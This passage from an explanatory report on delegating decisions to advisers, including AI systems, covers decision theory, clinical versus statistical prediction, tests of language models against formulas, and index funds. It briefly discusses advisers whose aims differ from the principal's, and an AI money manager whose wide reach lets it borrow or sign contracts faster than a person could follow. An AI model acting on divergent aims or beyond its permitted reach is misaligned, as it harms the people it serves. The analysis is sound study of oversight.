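Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which someone would do better not to look at the evidence. A clock face has 60 unmarked positions and one hand, and a person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. If the hand is at 53, she can narrow it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. Philosophers disagree about whether the example describes evidence correctly, since it requires that she cannot tell exactly what her glance has shown her, and Good's proof assumes that she can.

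### Advice that changes what other people do

The theorem also assumes that getting the information doesn't change the world. Skyrms illustrates this assumption in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

An adviser with its own aims may choose its advice based on how the principal will respond. But even honest, correct advice can harm her if other people know she follows it. Suppose moving would cost a tenant $1,000, and her assistant correctly tells her to accept any rent increase smaller than that. A landlord who knows this will ask for $990. If he instead knew that she would leave over any increase above $300, and replacing her would cost him $1,500, he would ask for $300. The tenant is $690 better off if he knows she follows this rule instead of the advice. The rule works only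 if he believes she would leave, because then he gains nothing by asking for more.

Game theorists have studied this effect in general. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a game where moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for being able to see the first player's move. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can buy a chance of learning what the other has done. A little of this information helps the buyer, but when it becomes too cheap, the opponent switches to a safer strategy and the buyer ends up worse off than if none had been for sale. The buyer would then like to commit to ignoring it. None of this applies to a saver choosing an index fund, because the market does not respond to what she knows.

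### Total trust

Weighing advice takes skill, and the principal may prefer simply to do what the adviser recommends. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out what she would have to believe for that to be reasonable. It defines deferring to an expert as preferring that any decision be made with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. It proves that this is equivalent to total trust, the condition introduced earlier, under which the principal expects a quantity to be at least t whenever she learns that the adviser does.

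Suppose a saver thinks her adviser is too optimistic, so that on learning the adviser expects a fund to return at least 8%, she would expect only 5%. An adviser with that expectation would choose the fund over a bond that is certain to pay 7%, but the saver would prefer the bond. A choice like this exists whenever the principal, on learning that the adviser expects at least a certain amount, would herself expect less than that amount. If this is true of even one amount, she will not want to delegate every decision.

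Total trust requires "at least t" rather than "exactly t" because an adviser may be less sure of its own opinions than it should be. In the saver's example, the adviser puts 80% on shares only when shares are going to win, so she should be certain they will win when she hears that forecast. She would be wrong to adopt its 80% as her own opinion, but she can safely let it place her bets.

Dorst and colleagues contrast this with an anti-expert, which puts 80% on whichever of two outcomes is false. Its opinions are very informative, since a principal who understood the pattern could win every time by betting against them, but she would lose every time if she let it decide. The difference in value between listening and deferring can therefore be as large as the stakes allow.

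Total trust covers every question, but people seldom defer to anyone on everything. Dorst and colleagues observe that you would defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### Advisers who want something different

Total trust is enough to delegate every decision only if the adviser shares the principal's values. Herrmann and colleagues start with shared values, then let the values differ, and finally let the adviser face different decisions from the principal's.

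The two-state example, in which a saver bets 1 on shares or bonds, shows how much a difference in values matters. When shares are going to win, the adviser gives them an 80% chance, so it expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on shares and −0.6 from betting on bonds. When bonds are going to win, it gives them a 90% chance, so it expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from shares and 0.8 from bonds. It recommends the right asset in both cases.

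A commission on shares doesn't change this advice if it is below 1.6 and the adviser also cares about the saver's winnings. Recommending shares when bonds are going to win would lower her expected winnings from 0.8 to −0.8, a loss of 1.6 that a smaller commission wouldn't outweigh. She therefore still wins every time by following the advice, so the adviser can be the better judge of this bet even if its aims are quite different from hers.

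The adviser could not be trusted with every decision, though. If two index funds hold the same shares, but one costs the saver $5 a year more and pays the adviser $10, the adviser will choose the more expensive fund. A much smaller commission would lead to the same mistake if the difference in cost were smaller still. This is the idea behind Herrmann and colleagues' theorem on universal delegation, which means handing over whatever decision may come up. For universal delegation, the adviser must share every strict preference that the principal would have once she knew its beliefs and aims, which leaves almost no room for their values to differ.

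Delegating a single kind of decision requires far less. In another of the paper's examples, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it does not. She does not yet know x. The threshold is x/(1 − x + x) = x, so anyone who thinks the chance of rain is higher than x should take the bet. The adviser will say either 60% or 40%. She believes it is badly underconfident, so that rain is certain when it says 60% and dry weather is certain when it says 40%.

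If x is 0.5, the adviser takes the bet exactly when it is going to rain, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with the 0 she would expect if she decided alone. If x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the adviser makes the same choice she would have made alone, so she loses nothing by delegating. She should therefore delegate whatever x is, even though she would sometimes disagree with the result. For example, at x = 0.9 the adviser refuses the bet when its own estimate is 60%, but she knows what 60% means and would want to accept.

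Better information does not always make up for different aims. Herrmann and colleagues imagine Alice, who can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values an open box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, whatever it contains. He therefore sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut for her, or leaves it shut when he should open it, and earns her only 1.92 on average. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his different aims lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. An adviser with Bob's aims and somewhat better information could be worth following.

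### Reach

An adviser may also have options that the principal lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of decisions an agent can access its *reach*. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open any box with an expected payoff of at least 0. Alice meets one of three boxes at random, with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut, so she earns 0.67 on average. Bob can also meet two others, with expected payoffs of 2.5 and 5, so he earns 1.9 on average. Alice would profit from hiring Bob for any fee below 1.23, even though he is no better informed than she is.

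For a saver, reach might mean that the assistant knows of a tax-free account she has never heard of. She should then compare the account with her index fund, since both are now open to her. Reach can even make up for hostility, because a principal gains by delegating to an adviser that wants to harm her if its worst option is better for her than her own best one.

Wider reach can also give an AI system worse options. A system that manages money may be able to borrow, sign contracts or negotiate with other systems faster than any person could follow, and some of these actions could harm the saver more than any mistake she could make herself. An assistant that only makes recommendations carries less of this risk, because she still has to carry out each step herself.

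### What the ideal model leaves out

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are ideal Bayesians. Such an agent has a definite probability for everything, revises it correctly on new evidence, and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They acknowledge that neural networks may not behave like this and may have preferences that are inconsistent or vary with the context.

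If an assistant recommends selling a fund when asked "should I sell?" and keeping it when asked "should I hold on?", it has no single set of beliefs and values for the principal to learn, so the theorem about universal delegation does not apply. The principal is not an ideal Bayesian either, as the example of the double-counting doctor shows.

The paper defends its requirements as a minimum. If delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment even when the adviser is rational and easy to understand, it is unlikely to require less when the adviser is opaque and inconsistent. This seems right as an argument against universal delegation, but it gives weaker support to the paper's more encouraging conclusion that delegating one kind of decision can be rational despite misalignment. The examples reach that conclusion by calculating what the adviser will do from its beliefs and aims,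 and nobody can do this calculation reliably for a real AI system.

A principal can compare her results when she follows the system's recommendations with her results under her default, without knowing why the system recommends what it does. The paper suggests this for repeated decisions. The principal delegates some of the time, records the payoffs and moves towards whichever choice does better. In the researchers' preliminary simulations, this procedure settled on the right policy. They warn that it suits low-stakes decisions, because it relies on learning from mistakes, and a single mistake can do serious harm when the stakes are high.

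### How wrong the estimate can be

To use the threshold, the principal has to estimate G, L, c and p. If she plans to hand over a whole class of decisions, she also needs some idea of the adviser's aims and reach. The stakes and costs are usually easier to estimate than p, because she can work them out from her own situation.

Writing $p^*$ for the threshold, the average gain from following the advice is

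$$(G+L)(p-p^*)$$

The right decision changes once her error in p is larger than the distance between her estimate and the threshold. With G = 2, L = 8 and no cost, the threshold is 0.8, so at an estimate of 0.85 she expects to gain 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on average by following the advice. If p is really 0.79, she should have kept to the default. Whitmeyer has a similar example with a gain of 20 and a loss of 30, so the threshold is 0.6. Someone who puts p at 0.625 when it is really 0.5625, an error of about six percentage points, follows the advice and loses 1.9 on average, even though the advice was free.

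Being unsure about p does not by itself change the decision, because the saver can use an average. If she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.95, she can use 0.85. An estimate that is too high on average, for instance because the adviser sounds confident, can lead her to follow advice she should ignore. When the threshold is high, overestimating p is also more dangerous than underestimating it. The saver can lose up to 8 by wrongly following advice but forgo at most 2 by wrongly ignoring it.

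An error in the stakes can also flip the decision. At p = 0.85 and G = 2, the advice stops being worth following once L is above 11.3. A saver who estimates her possible loss at $8,000 when it is really $12,000 will make the wrong choice even if she has p right.

She would normally estimate p from a record of similar recommendations. Suppose an adviser has recommended departing from the default 20 times and been right 17 times (85%). If she initially considered every value of p equally likely, she should estimate p at 18/22, or 0.82, barely above her threshold of 0.8. If she began slightly more skeptical, as if she had already seen the adviser be right twice and wrong twice, her estimate should be 19/24, or 0.79, and she should stay with the index fund. She would need about 200 such cases before a success rate of 85% was clearly different from 80%. For the decision about the mole, where the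 threshold is 0.2, these 20 cases would be more than enough.

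## Testing the adviser against a formula

An 85% success rate is no reason to follow an adviser if a simple formula would have been right in 90% of the same cases. Psychologists have compared human experts with formulas in this way for almost a century, and a principal can use the same method to test an AI system.

### Experts against formulas

The earliest comparison of experts with a formula that Grove and Meehl knew of when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) was made in Illinois in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 paroled offenders and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offenses, were favorable or unfavorable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who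 would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone.

Later studies often gave the experts more information. In 1943, college counselors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists and a 30-item scale each predicted how much patients with schizophrenia would improve. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Some items on the scale were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient.

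The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and Grove and Meehl later counted that one as a draw because its statistics were inflated. Meehl also distinguished the kind of facts used from the method of combining them. A formula can use a nurse's remark that a patient is withdrawn just as easily as a test score. The dispute is over whether a person or a formula should turn the facts into a prediction.

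In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust took the argument to a wider audience in *Science*. By then, formulas had matched or beaten experts in almost all of nearly 100 comparisons. The three psychologists set two conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula must use the same data, and the formula must be tested on new cases, because it will look more accurate than it is on the cases used to build it.

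William Grove led the largest count, a meta-analysis of 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl count a study as a win only if one side led by at least roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and 64 were draws. The eight wins for experts had nothing obvious in common. The full report, published in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered only mental health practitioners and drew on 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous of those studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners.

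The gap looks smaller in medicine. A recent systematic review of 41 studies compared doctors' prognoses with those of statistical models. The models ranked a median of 73% of patient pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the doctors. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no clear difference, 31 favored the models and 35 favored the doctors. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence for either side, but it does not fit Grove and Meehl's description of the research as "almost 100% consistent".

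That description also depends on counting draws as wins for the formulas, which is reasonable when the formula is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. A language model costs very little to ask, so a draw between it and a formula has to be settled on other grounds, such as which one the principal can check.

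### Why the formula usually wins

Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, demonstrated this with the 861 psychiatric patients from Dawes's review. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 test scores to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he checked both against those diagnoses, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 pairs.

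The result held on new cases. When Goldberg built the formulas from half the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% of the formulas still beat their psychologist. When he built them from only a tenth of the patients, 72% did.

An equation explains how an imitation can beat the original. Write $r_{judge}$ and $r_{formula}$ for the correlations of the psychologist's judgments and of the imitating formula with the true diagnoses. Then

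$$r_{judge}=G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2},\qquad r_{formula}=G\,R_e$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnosis, and $G$ is how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with the best one. $R_s$ is how closely the psychologist sticks to his own weighting, and $C$ is any skill that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

For the typical psychologist, $R_e$ was 0.46, $G$ was 0.68, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency reduces the psychologist's score to 77% of that, or 0.24, and insight into unusual patterns adds 0.05, for a total of 0.29. (The observed figure was 0.28, and the difference is due to rounding.) The typical psychologist therefore lost more from inconsistency (0.07) than they gained from insight (0.05).

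Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists removed much of the inconsistency and did better than the typical formula, at 0.35. But a simple actuarial formula, which added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, so consistency is only part of the explanation. A formula fitted to outcomes also gives each fact roughly the right weight, while people have to guess the weights, and practice does not seem to help them much. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges the right answer after each of 861 cases, and they still did much worse than a simple formula. Grove and Meehl found that neither experience nor years of training made much difference.

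Boredom and illness also don't affect a formula. Meehl compared the expert's task to a supermarket checkout, where nobody would want the clerk to estimate the total by looking over the basket.

### The clinicians' objections

In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl counted, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. The comparisons were therefore fair to the experts in this respect.

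Grove and Meehl also reply to 17 common objections, including some clinicians' claim that their real work is to understand patients and help them change, not to make predictions. Choosing a treatment involves predicting that it will work better than another or than none. The studies also covered serious predictions, including recovery from cancer, parole violations and business failures. The objection still has some force, because every study needs an outcome that somebody can record. The research therefore covers relapse and survival much better than whether therapy has made someone's life more worth living.

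Other clinicians felt that treating a person as a statistic harms them. Grove and Meehl ask readers to imagine a patient deciding on a risky operation who wants to know how often it works and how often people die. A surgeon who replied that the percentages don't matter because every patient is unique would not be reassuring. If a formula chooses the right treatment for 60 patients in 100 and a clinician for 50, relying on the clinician gives ten more of them the wrong treatment.

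The harder problem is that an individual belongs to many groups at once. Meehl, then 75, used his own chance of dying within a year as an example. The estimate rose when an actuary allowed for his damaged heart valve and fell again for his daily five-mile walk. Each figure is correct for the group it describes, and statistics alone cannot determine which group to use. A clinician, however, faces the same difficulty without any counts to work from. Grove and Meehl accept that a rare and decisive fact should overrule a formula, but think experts far too often believe they have found one.

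### Which side an AI adviser is on

A statistical predictor, such as a credit score, is an actuarial method that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it can still be needlessly complicated. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tests a new kind of neural network trained on many simulated tables of data. The study focuses on calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. The new networks did not achieve good calibration with less data than penalized logistic regression, an established weighted formula. They helped mainly when the samples were very small.

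Simple formulas also hold up well in criminal justice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compares a point score with CatBoost, a much more complex method that combines many decision trees. The two predicted reoffending equally well, with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy among people who reoffended and its accuracy among people who did not.

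RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons use, did much worse. Its overall accuracy looked similar, but only because it mostly predicted the more common outcome. The two newer models reduced the rate of missed reoffenders by more than 65%. A principal should therefore test the formula as well as the adviser.

A language model's verdict is closer to clinical judgment, and it may change if someone asks again. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had several OpenAI models rate the severity of each disease three times. The standard deviation of the three ratings was 2.02 for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 1.16 for the larger o3.

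Newer models can give even more consistent answers. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol three times how long each cancer patient would live, its estimates typically varied by about a quarter of a year. The estimates were off by more than two years on average, so random variation accounted for only a small part of the error. For nearly all the cancers, the model increasingly underestimated survival at longer horizons, and asking it again would not correct that.

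Changes in wording or layout are another source of inconsistency. *REACT-LLM* gave language models the same hospital records in five formats, including plain rows of data and a written narrative. Large proprietary models did best with plain rows, while smaller models did better with the narrative. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own case has no way of knowing which layout suits it, whereas a formula gives the same answer regardless of layout.

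### Language models against formulas

In the medical results, formulas mostly do better when there is enough data to fit one. In *REACT-LLM*, the fitted models learned from 6,600 patients, while the 15 language models, released in 2024 and 2025, relied on general knowledge. The table gives the share of patient pairs that each method put in the right order; random guessing scores 0.50. The last column shows the best language model for each outcome, which slightly overstates how well the language models did.

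| Outcome | Logistic regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The language models were reasonably good at predicting death, but 13 of the 15 did worse than chance on readmission. This may be because 27% of the patients died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. If those patients stayed in the sample, a formula fitted to outcomes would have allowed for their deaths, while a language model that rated the sickest patients as the most likely to return would have ranked patients in the wrong order.

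GPT-5.6 Sol came much closer to the fitted formulas in the cancer study. For lung cancer in one group of patients, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the statistical model trained on such patients. The gap was wider for colorectal cancer in the other group, with errors of 7.7 and 6.5 years respectively. The second group's records were private, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have memorized them. A hospital cannot assume that results from elsewhere, whether for the AI or the formulas, will hold for its own patients.

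Language models do best when they read text that a formula cannot use. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) had a GPT model read clinical notes and rate each patient's risk of readmission, risk of death and overall health. A simple statistical model that used only these ratings consistently beat one that used 70 facts from the patients' electronic records. The rating for risk of death alone correctly ranked 82% of patient pairs for death within a year.

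The notes contained information about treatment and prognosis that the 70 facts left out, so this was not a fair comparison of two ways of combining facts. But it does suggest that a language model could usefully do the reading and rating while a formula fitted to outcomes makes the prediction. The psychiatrists of 1941 had the same role as the language model when their impressions became items on the electroshock scale.

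Evidence from criminal justice supports the same conclusion. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model to predict which defendants would reoffend, based on a table of background facts the researchers already had. The predictions explained nothing beyond what the table already explained. The facts in the table also predicted reoffending poorly, so there may have been little for any method to find. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), by contrast, used AI systems to measure features of written exchanges in a low-security correctional facility. Those measures strongly predicted reoffending, although the standard records there contained little useful information.

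### AI forecasters

Questions about politics or the economy rarely have thousands of similar cases, so researchers usually compare AI forecasters with base rates and skilled people. They often score the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

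A Brier score is hard to interpret without a base rate. If 10% of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers "10%" every time, without reading the questions, scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. An AI system that scored 0.10 on those questions would sound accurate but would do worse than that person, since lower scores are better.

The best human forecasters are *superforecasters*, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing test of language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Language models were already more accurate than the typical member of the public.

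The institute projected from its trend line that language models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so a principal should no longer assume that the best human forecasters are ahead. She should look up current scores on questions like her own. If a prediction market covers the question, she should include its price in the comparison, because an AI system that can look up the price may do little more than repeat it.

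### How to run the test

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients to telephone after discharge because they are likely to be readmitted. An AI system offers to pick them, and the hospital already has a point score. It could run the test like this:

1. Write down the outcome, the scoring rule and the lead the AI system needs in order to replace the point score. The study of tabular foundation models did this before collecting its main results, and specified what would count as better, worse or equivalent.
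2. Choose the competitors. The point score is one and the base rate is another. If the hospital has enough past cases, it can add a fitted formula.
3. Collect cases that played no part in building the formula or training the AI system. Old cases are fine if they are private. Public ones are risky, because a language model may have read how they ended.
4. Give both sides the same information. If the AI system also gets the doctors' notes, run it a second time without them, to separate the value of the notes from the quality of its judgment.
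5. Require a forecast for every patient. The Illinois psychiatrists could leave difficult cases undecided, and an AI system that declines to answer the hard ones will look better than it is.
6. Ask the AI system about each patient several times, in fresh conversations, with the facts reordered and the question reworded.
7. Score the single answers and the averaged answers separately.

The repeated questions show how much accuracy the AI system loses through inconsistency. Suppose its majority answer is right for 75% of patients, but one answer in ten differs from the majority at random. A single answer is then right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. The hospital could recover the lost five percentage points by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer, much as averaging helped Goldberg's psychologists. If the answers hardly vary and accuracy is still poor,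 asking again will not help.

If the AI system gives probabilities, the hospital should also check their calibration. The tabular study recommends recalibrating a fitted model on at least 500 local patients when its builders had little data or worked with a different population. Systematic errors, such as survival estimates that are always too low, are easier to correct than random ones.

### How many cases it takes

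For yes-or-no predictions, only the cases in which the AI system and the formula disagree can show which is better, since in all the others they are both right or both wrong. Let $D$ be the share of cases in which they disagree and $d$ the difference in accuracy that the hospital wants to detect. The number of cases it needs is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,D}{d^2}$$

The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

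| Share of cases with disagreement | Cases to detect a 5-point difference | Cases to detect a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 471 | 118 |
| 25% | 785 | 196 |
| 40% | 1,256 | 314 |

Suppose the AI system is right for 75% of patients and the point score for 70%, and they disagree on 25%. Out of every 100 patients, only the AI system is right for 15 and only the point score is right for 10. To detect this five-point difference, the hospital needs 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 785 patients. With only 100, an observed lead of five points would be compatible with anything from a five-point deficit to a 15-point lead. Asking about each of the 100 patients five times would still leave the sample size at 100.

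Testing the AI system and the point score on the same 785 patients saves a lot of work, because testing them on separate groups would require about 1,250 patients in each. The hospital can save more work by tracking outcomes only for the roughly 196 patients on whom the two disagree, but then it would not learn how accurate either one is overall.

The principal can also use the disagreements to calculate the probability she compares with her threshold. If the point score is the default, this probability, p, is the share of disagreements in which the AI system turns out to be right, here 15 out of 25, or 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so p is high enough to justify following the AI system. If a wrong departure from the default loses four times as much as a right one gains, the threshold rises to 0.8 and p is too low. The hospital should calculate p separately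 for patients whom only the AI system would telephone and patients whom only the point score would, because an unnecessary call does much less harm than a missed readmission.

A test result applies to the version of the AI system that was tested, and developers release new versions every few months. A hospital that waits a year for outcomes may have results only for a model it can no longer use. To avoid this, it can save the test cases with their outcomes and test each new version on them, provided they stay private and never become training data. It could not retest a human expert this way once the expert had learned the outcomes.

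## Index funds as a test case

A hospital that wants to compare an AI system with a point score has to collect its own cases, but in investing, paid experts have competed against a simple rule for decades, with real money and public results. Part of the argument for that rule does not depend on data.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

The economist William Sharpe made the argument in a short 1991 article. Passive investors hold every stock in the market in proportion to its total value, and active investors hold any other mix. Together they own the whole market, so their combined return before costs is the market return. Passive investors earn exactly that return, so active investors as a group must earn it too.

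Suppose all shares are worth $100 billion, of which passive investors own $40 billion and active investors own $60 billion. Prices rise by 8%, which adds $8 billion. Passive investors gain 8% of $40 billion, or $3.2 billion. Active investors gain the other $4.8 billion, which is also 8% of what they own. One active investor can do better than 8% only if another does worse. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so after costs the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passive one.

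The argument holds however good the managers are. If every manager became twice as good at judging companies, their average return before costs would still be the market return. But the argument applies only to the average actively managed dollar. Professional funds could all beat the market if amateurs lost enough money to them, and only the funds' records can show whether that happens.

Small differences in cost add up over a working life. The table shows what $10,000 becomes in 30 years if the market returns 8% a year.

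| Yearly fee | Return after the fee | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | $100,627 |
| 0.05% (a cheap index fund) | 7.95% | $99,238 |
| 0.8% (an active fund) | 7.2% | $80,509 |

An investor in the active fund ends up with 19% less than an investor in the index fund. To make up the difference, the manager would have to beat the market by an average of 0.75 percentage points a year for 30 years. Levine (2026), in *AI Can Manage Your Mutual Fund*, recalls that ordinary people routinely gave their money to such managers until finance academics pointed out that investors could simply buy every stock.

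### Two objections

In 2018 the economist Lasse Pedersen objected that Sharpe's passive investors never trade, while real index funds have to. Companies go public, issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop members. Each time, index funds must trade, often with active investors who can choose their price.

Suppose new companies join the $100 billion market, and index funds pay $840 million for shares that active investors bought for $800 million. The $40 million difference is 0.1% of the passive investors' holdings and 0.07% of the active investors'. This narrows the gap between the two groups' returns after fees by 0.17 percentage points, less than a quarter of the difference in fees in the table above. Index funds would have to trade much more, or on much worse terms, before active investors' gains covered their higher fees on average. This is more likely with bonds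 than with shares, because bonds mature and borrowers constantly issue new ones.

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that poor returns for investors do not prove that managers lack skill. A manager might be able to earn $20 million a year more than the market but have no further good ideas. If her fund holds $1 billion, she beats the market by 2%, and after a fee of 0.8% her investors are 1.2% ahead. This attracts more money from other investors. Once the fund holds $2.5 billion, her $20 million is only 0.8% of it, which just covers the fee. Her investors then earn the market return, and she collects the whole $20 million in fees.

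Both objections leave the investor with much the same decision. Pedersen's objection changes the size of active investors' average shortfall, and might eliminate it for some kinds of asset. Berk and Green's model explains how an adviser can be a real expert and still leave the client no better off. Under their model, investors should roughly break even, but in US shares they have done worse.

### The scorecards

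Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) covers about 9,200 US funds with $29 trillion in assets. It counts an active fund as a success only if the fund survived the whole period and beat the average index fund of the same kind, after fees. Counting closed funds as failures makes the success rate much lower. For example, if 40 of 100 active funds close and 13 of the remaining 60 beat the index fund average, the success rate is 13%, compared with 22% among the surviving funds alone.

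The first two columns of figures below show success rates for periods ending in June 2026. The last column applies the earlier threshold to an investor who picks an active fund at random and holds it for ten years. It shows how much a winning fund must gain, for every dollar a losing fund costs, to make the pick worthwhile.

| Active funds | Success over 1 year | Success over 10 years | Gain needed per $1 of loss |
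|---|---|---|---|
| US large companies | 27% | 13% | $6.70 |
| US mid-sized companies | 47% | 25% | $3.00 |
| US small companies | 49% | 29% | $2.40 |
| Real estate | 61% | 43% | $1.30 |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% | $1.20 |

Funds that invest in large US companies fall far short of the required $6.70. The typical surviving fund trailed its index rivals, and the losing funds trailed by more than the winning funds led. Funds that specialize in large, fast-growing companies have the worst record. Over 20 years, 66% of them closed and fewer than 1% beat the average index fund.

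Success rates can understate how well the average dollar in active funds does. In 16 of 20 categories, the average dollar in active funds did better than the average fund, because investors tended to choose the cheaper and better ones. In funds holding large, modestly priced US companies, the average active dollar and the average passive dollar both earned 11.7% a year over the decade. In large growth funds, the average passive dollar earned 2 percentage points more a year than the average active dollar.

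Low fees improve an active fund's chances but don't make it a good bet in every category. Among large-company funds, 22% of the cheapest fifth succeeded over ten years, compared with 9% of the most expensive fifth. Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates ticked up* (2026) lists diversified emerging markets, US real estate and intermediate core bonds as three categories in which choosing a cheap active fund raises the odds of success above 50%.

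Bonds are the clearest exception to the index-fund rule. Active US bond funds still lost to index funds slightly more often than they beat them over the decade, but Morningstar found that the winners gained more than the losers lost. Morningstar's 2026 report on European funds also finds that indexing is less efficient for bonds than for shares, as Pedersen's objection would suggest. Some of the US funds' success may not be due to skill, because they tend to lend to riskier borrowers than index funds do, which pays well until more of those borrowers default.

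One-year results are weak evidence for choosing between active and index funds. In a single year, the success rate of active funds rose from 4% to 34% for corporate bonds and from 35% to 70% for emerging markets. An investor who switched to whichever funds had just done well would have been reacting mostly to market conditions.

### Language models as stock pickers

An AI system that beats the market may have chosen its stocks well, or it may have held more of whatever happened to rise. *Alpha* is the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the portfolio's exposures to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. To estimate it, researchers fit an equation like this one to a portfolio's daily returns:

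$$r_t=\alpha+\beta_M M_t+\beta_S S_t+\beta_G G_t+\beta_W W_t+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the portfolio's return minus that of Treasury bills, and $M_t$ is the market's return minus that of Treasury bills. The next three terms represent investment styles. $S_t$ and $G_t$ are the returns of small companies and growth stocks, each minus the market's, and $W_t$ is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with that factor, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Suppose the market beats Treasury bills by 12 percentage points in a year. A portfolio with a market β of 0.5 and no other exposures should beat bills by 6 points. If it beats them by 8, its alpha is 2 points.

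*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this equation to 91 simulated trading runs by six language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks. Every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines, then placed orders, which were filled at the next day's opening price with trading costs deducted. The runs covered a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

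The table gives total returns for runs in which Wang hid company names and dates. For the language models, it shows the best and worst model averages in each period.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst language model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal split of the 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
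| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

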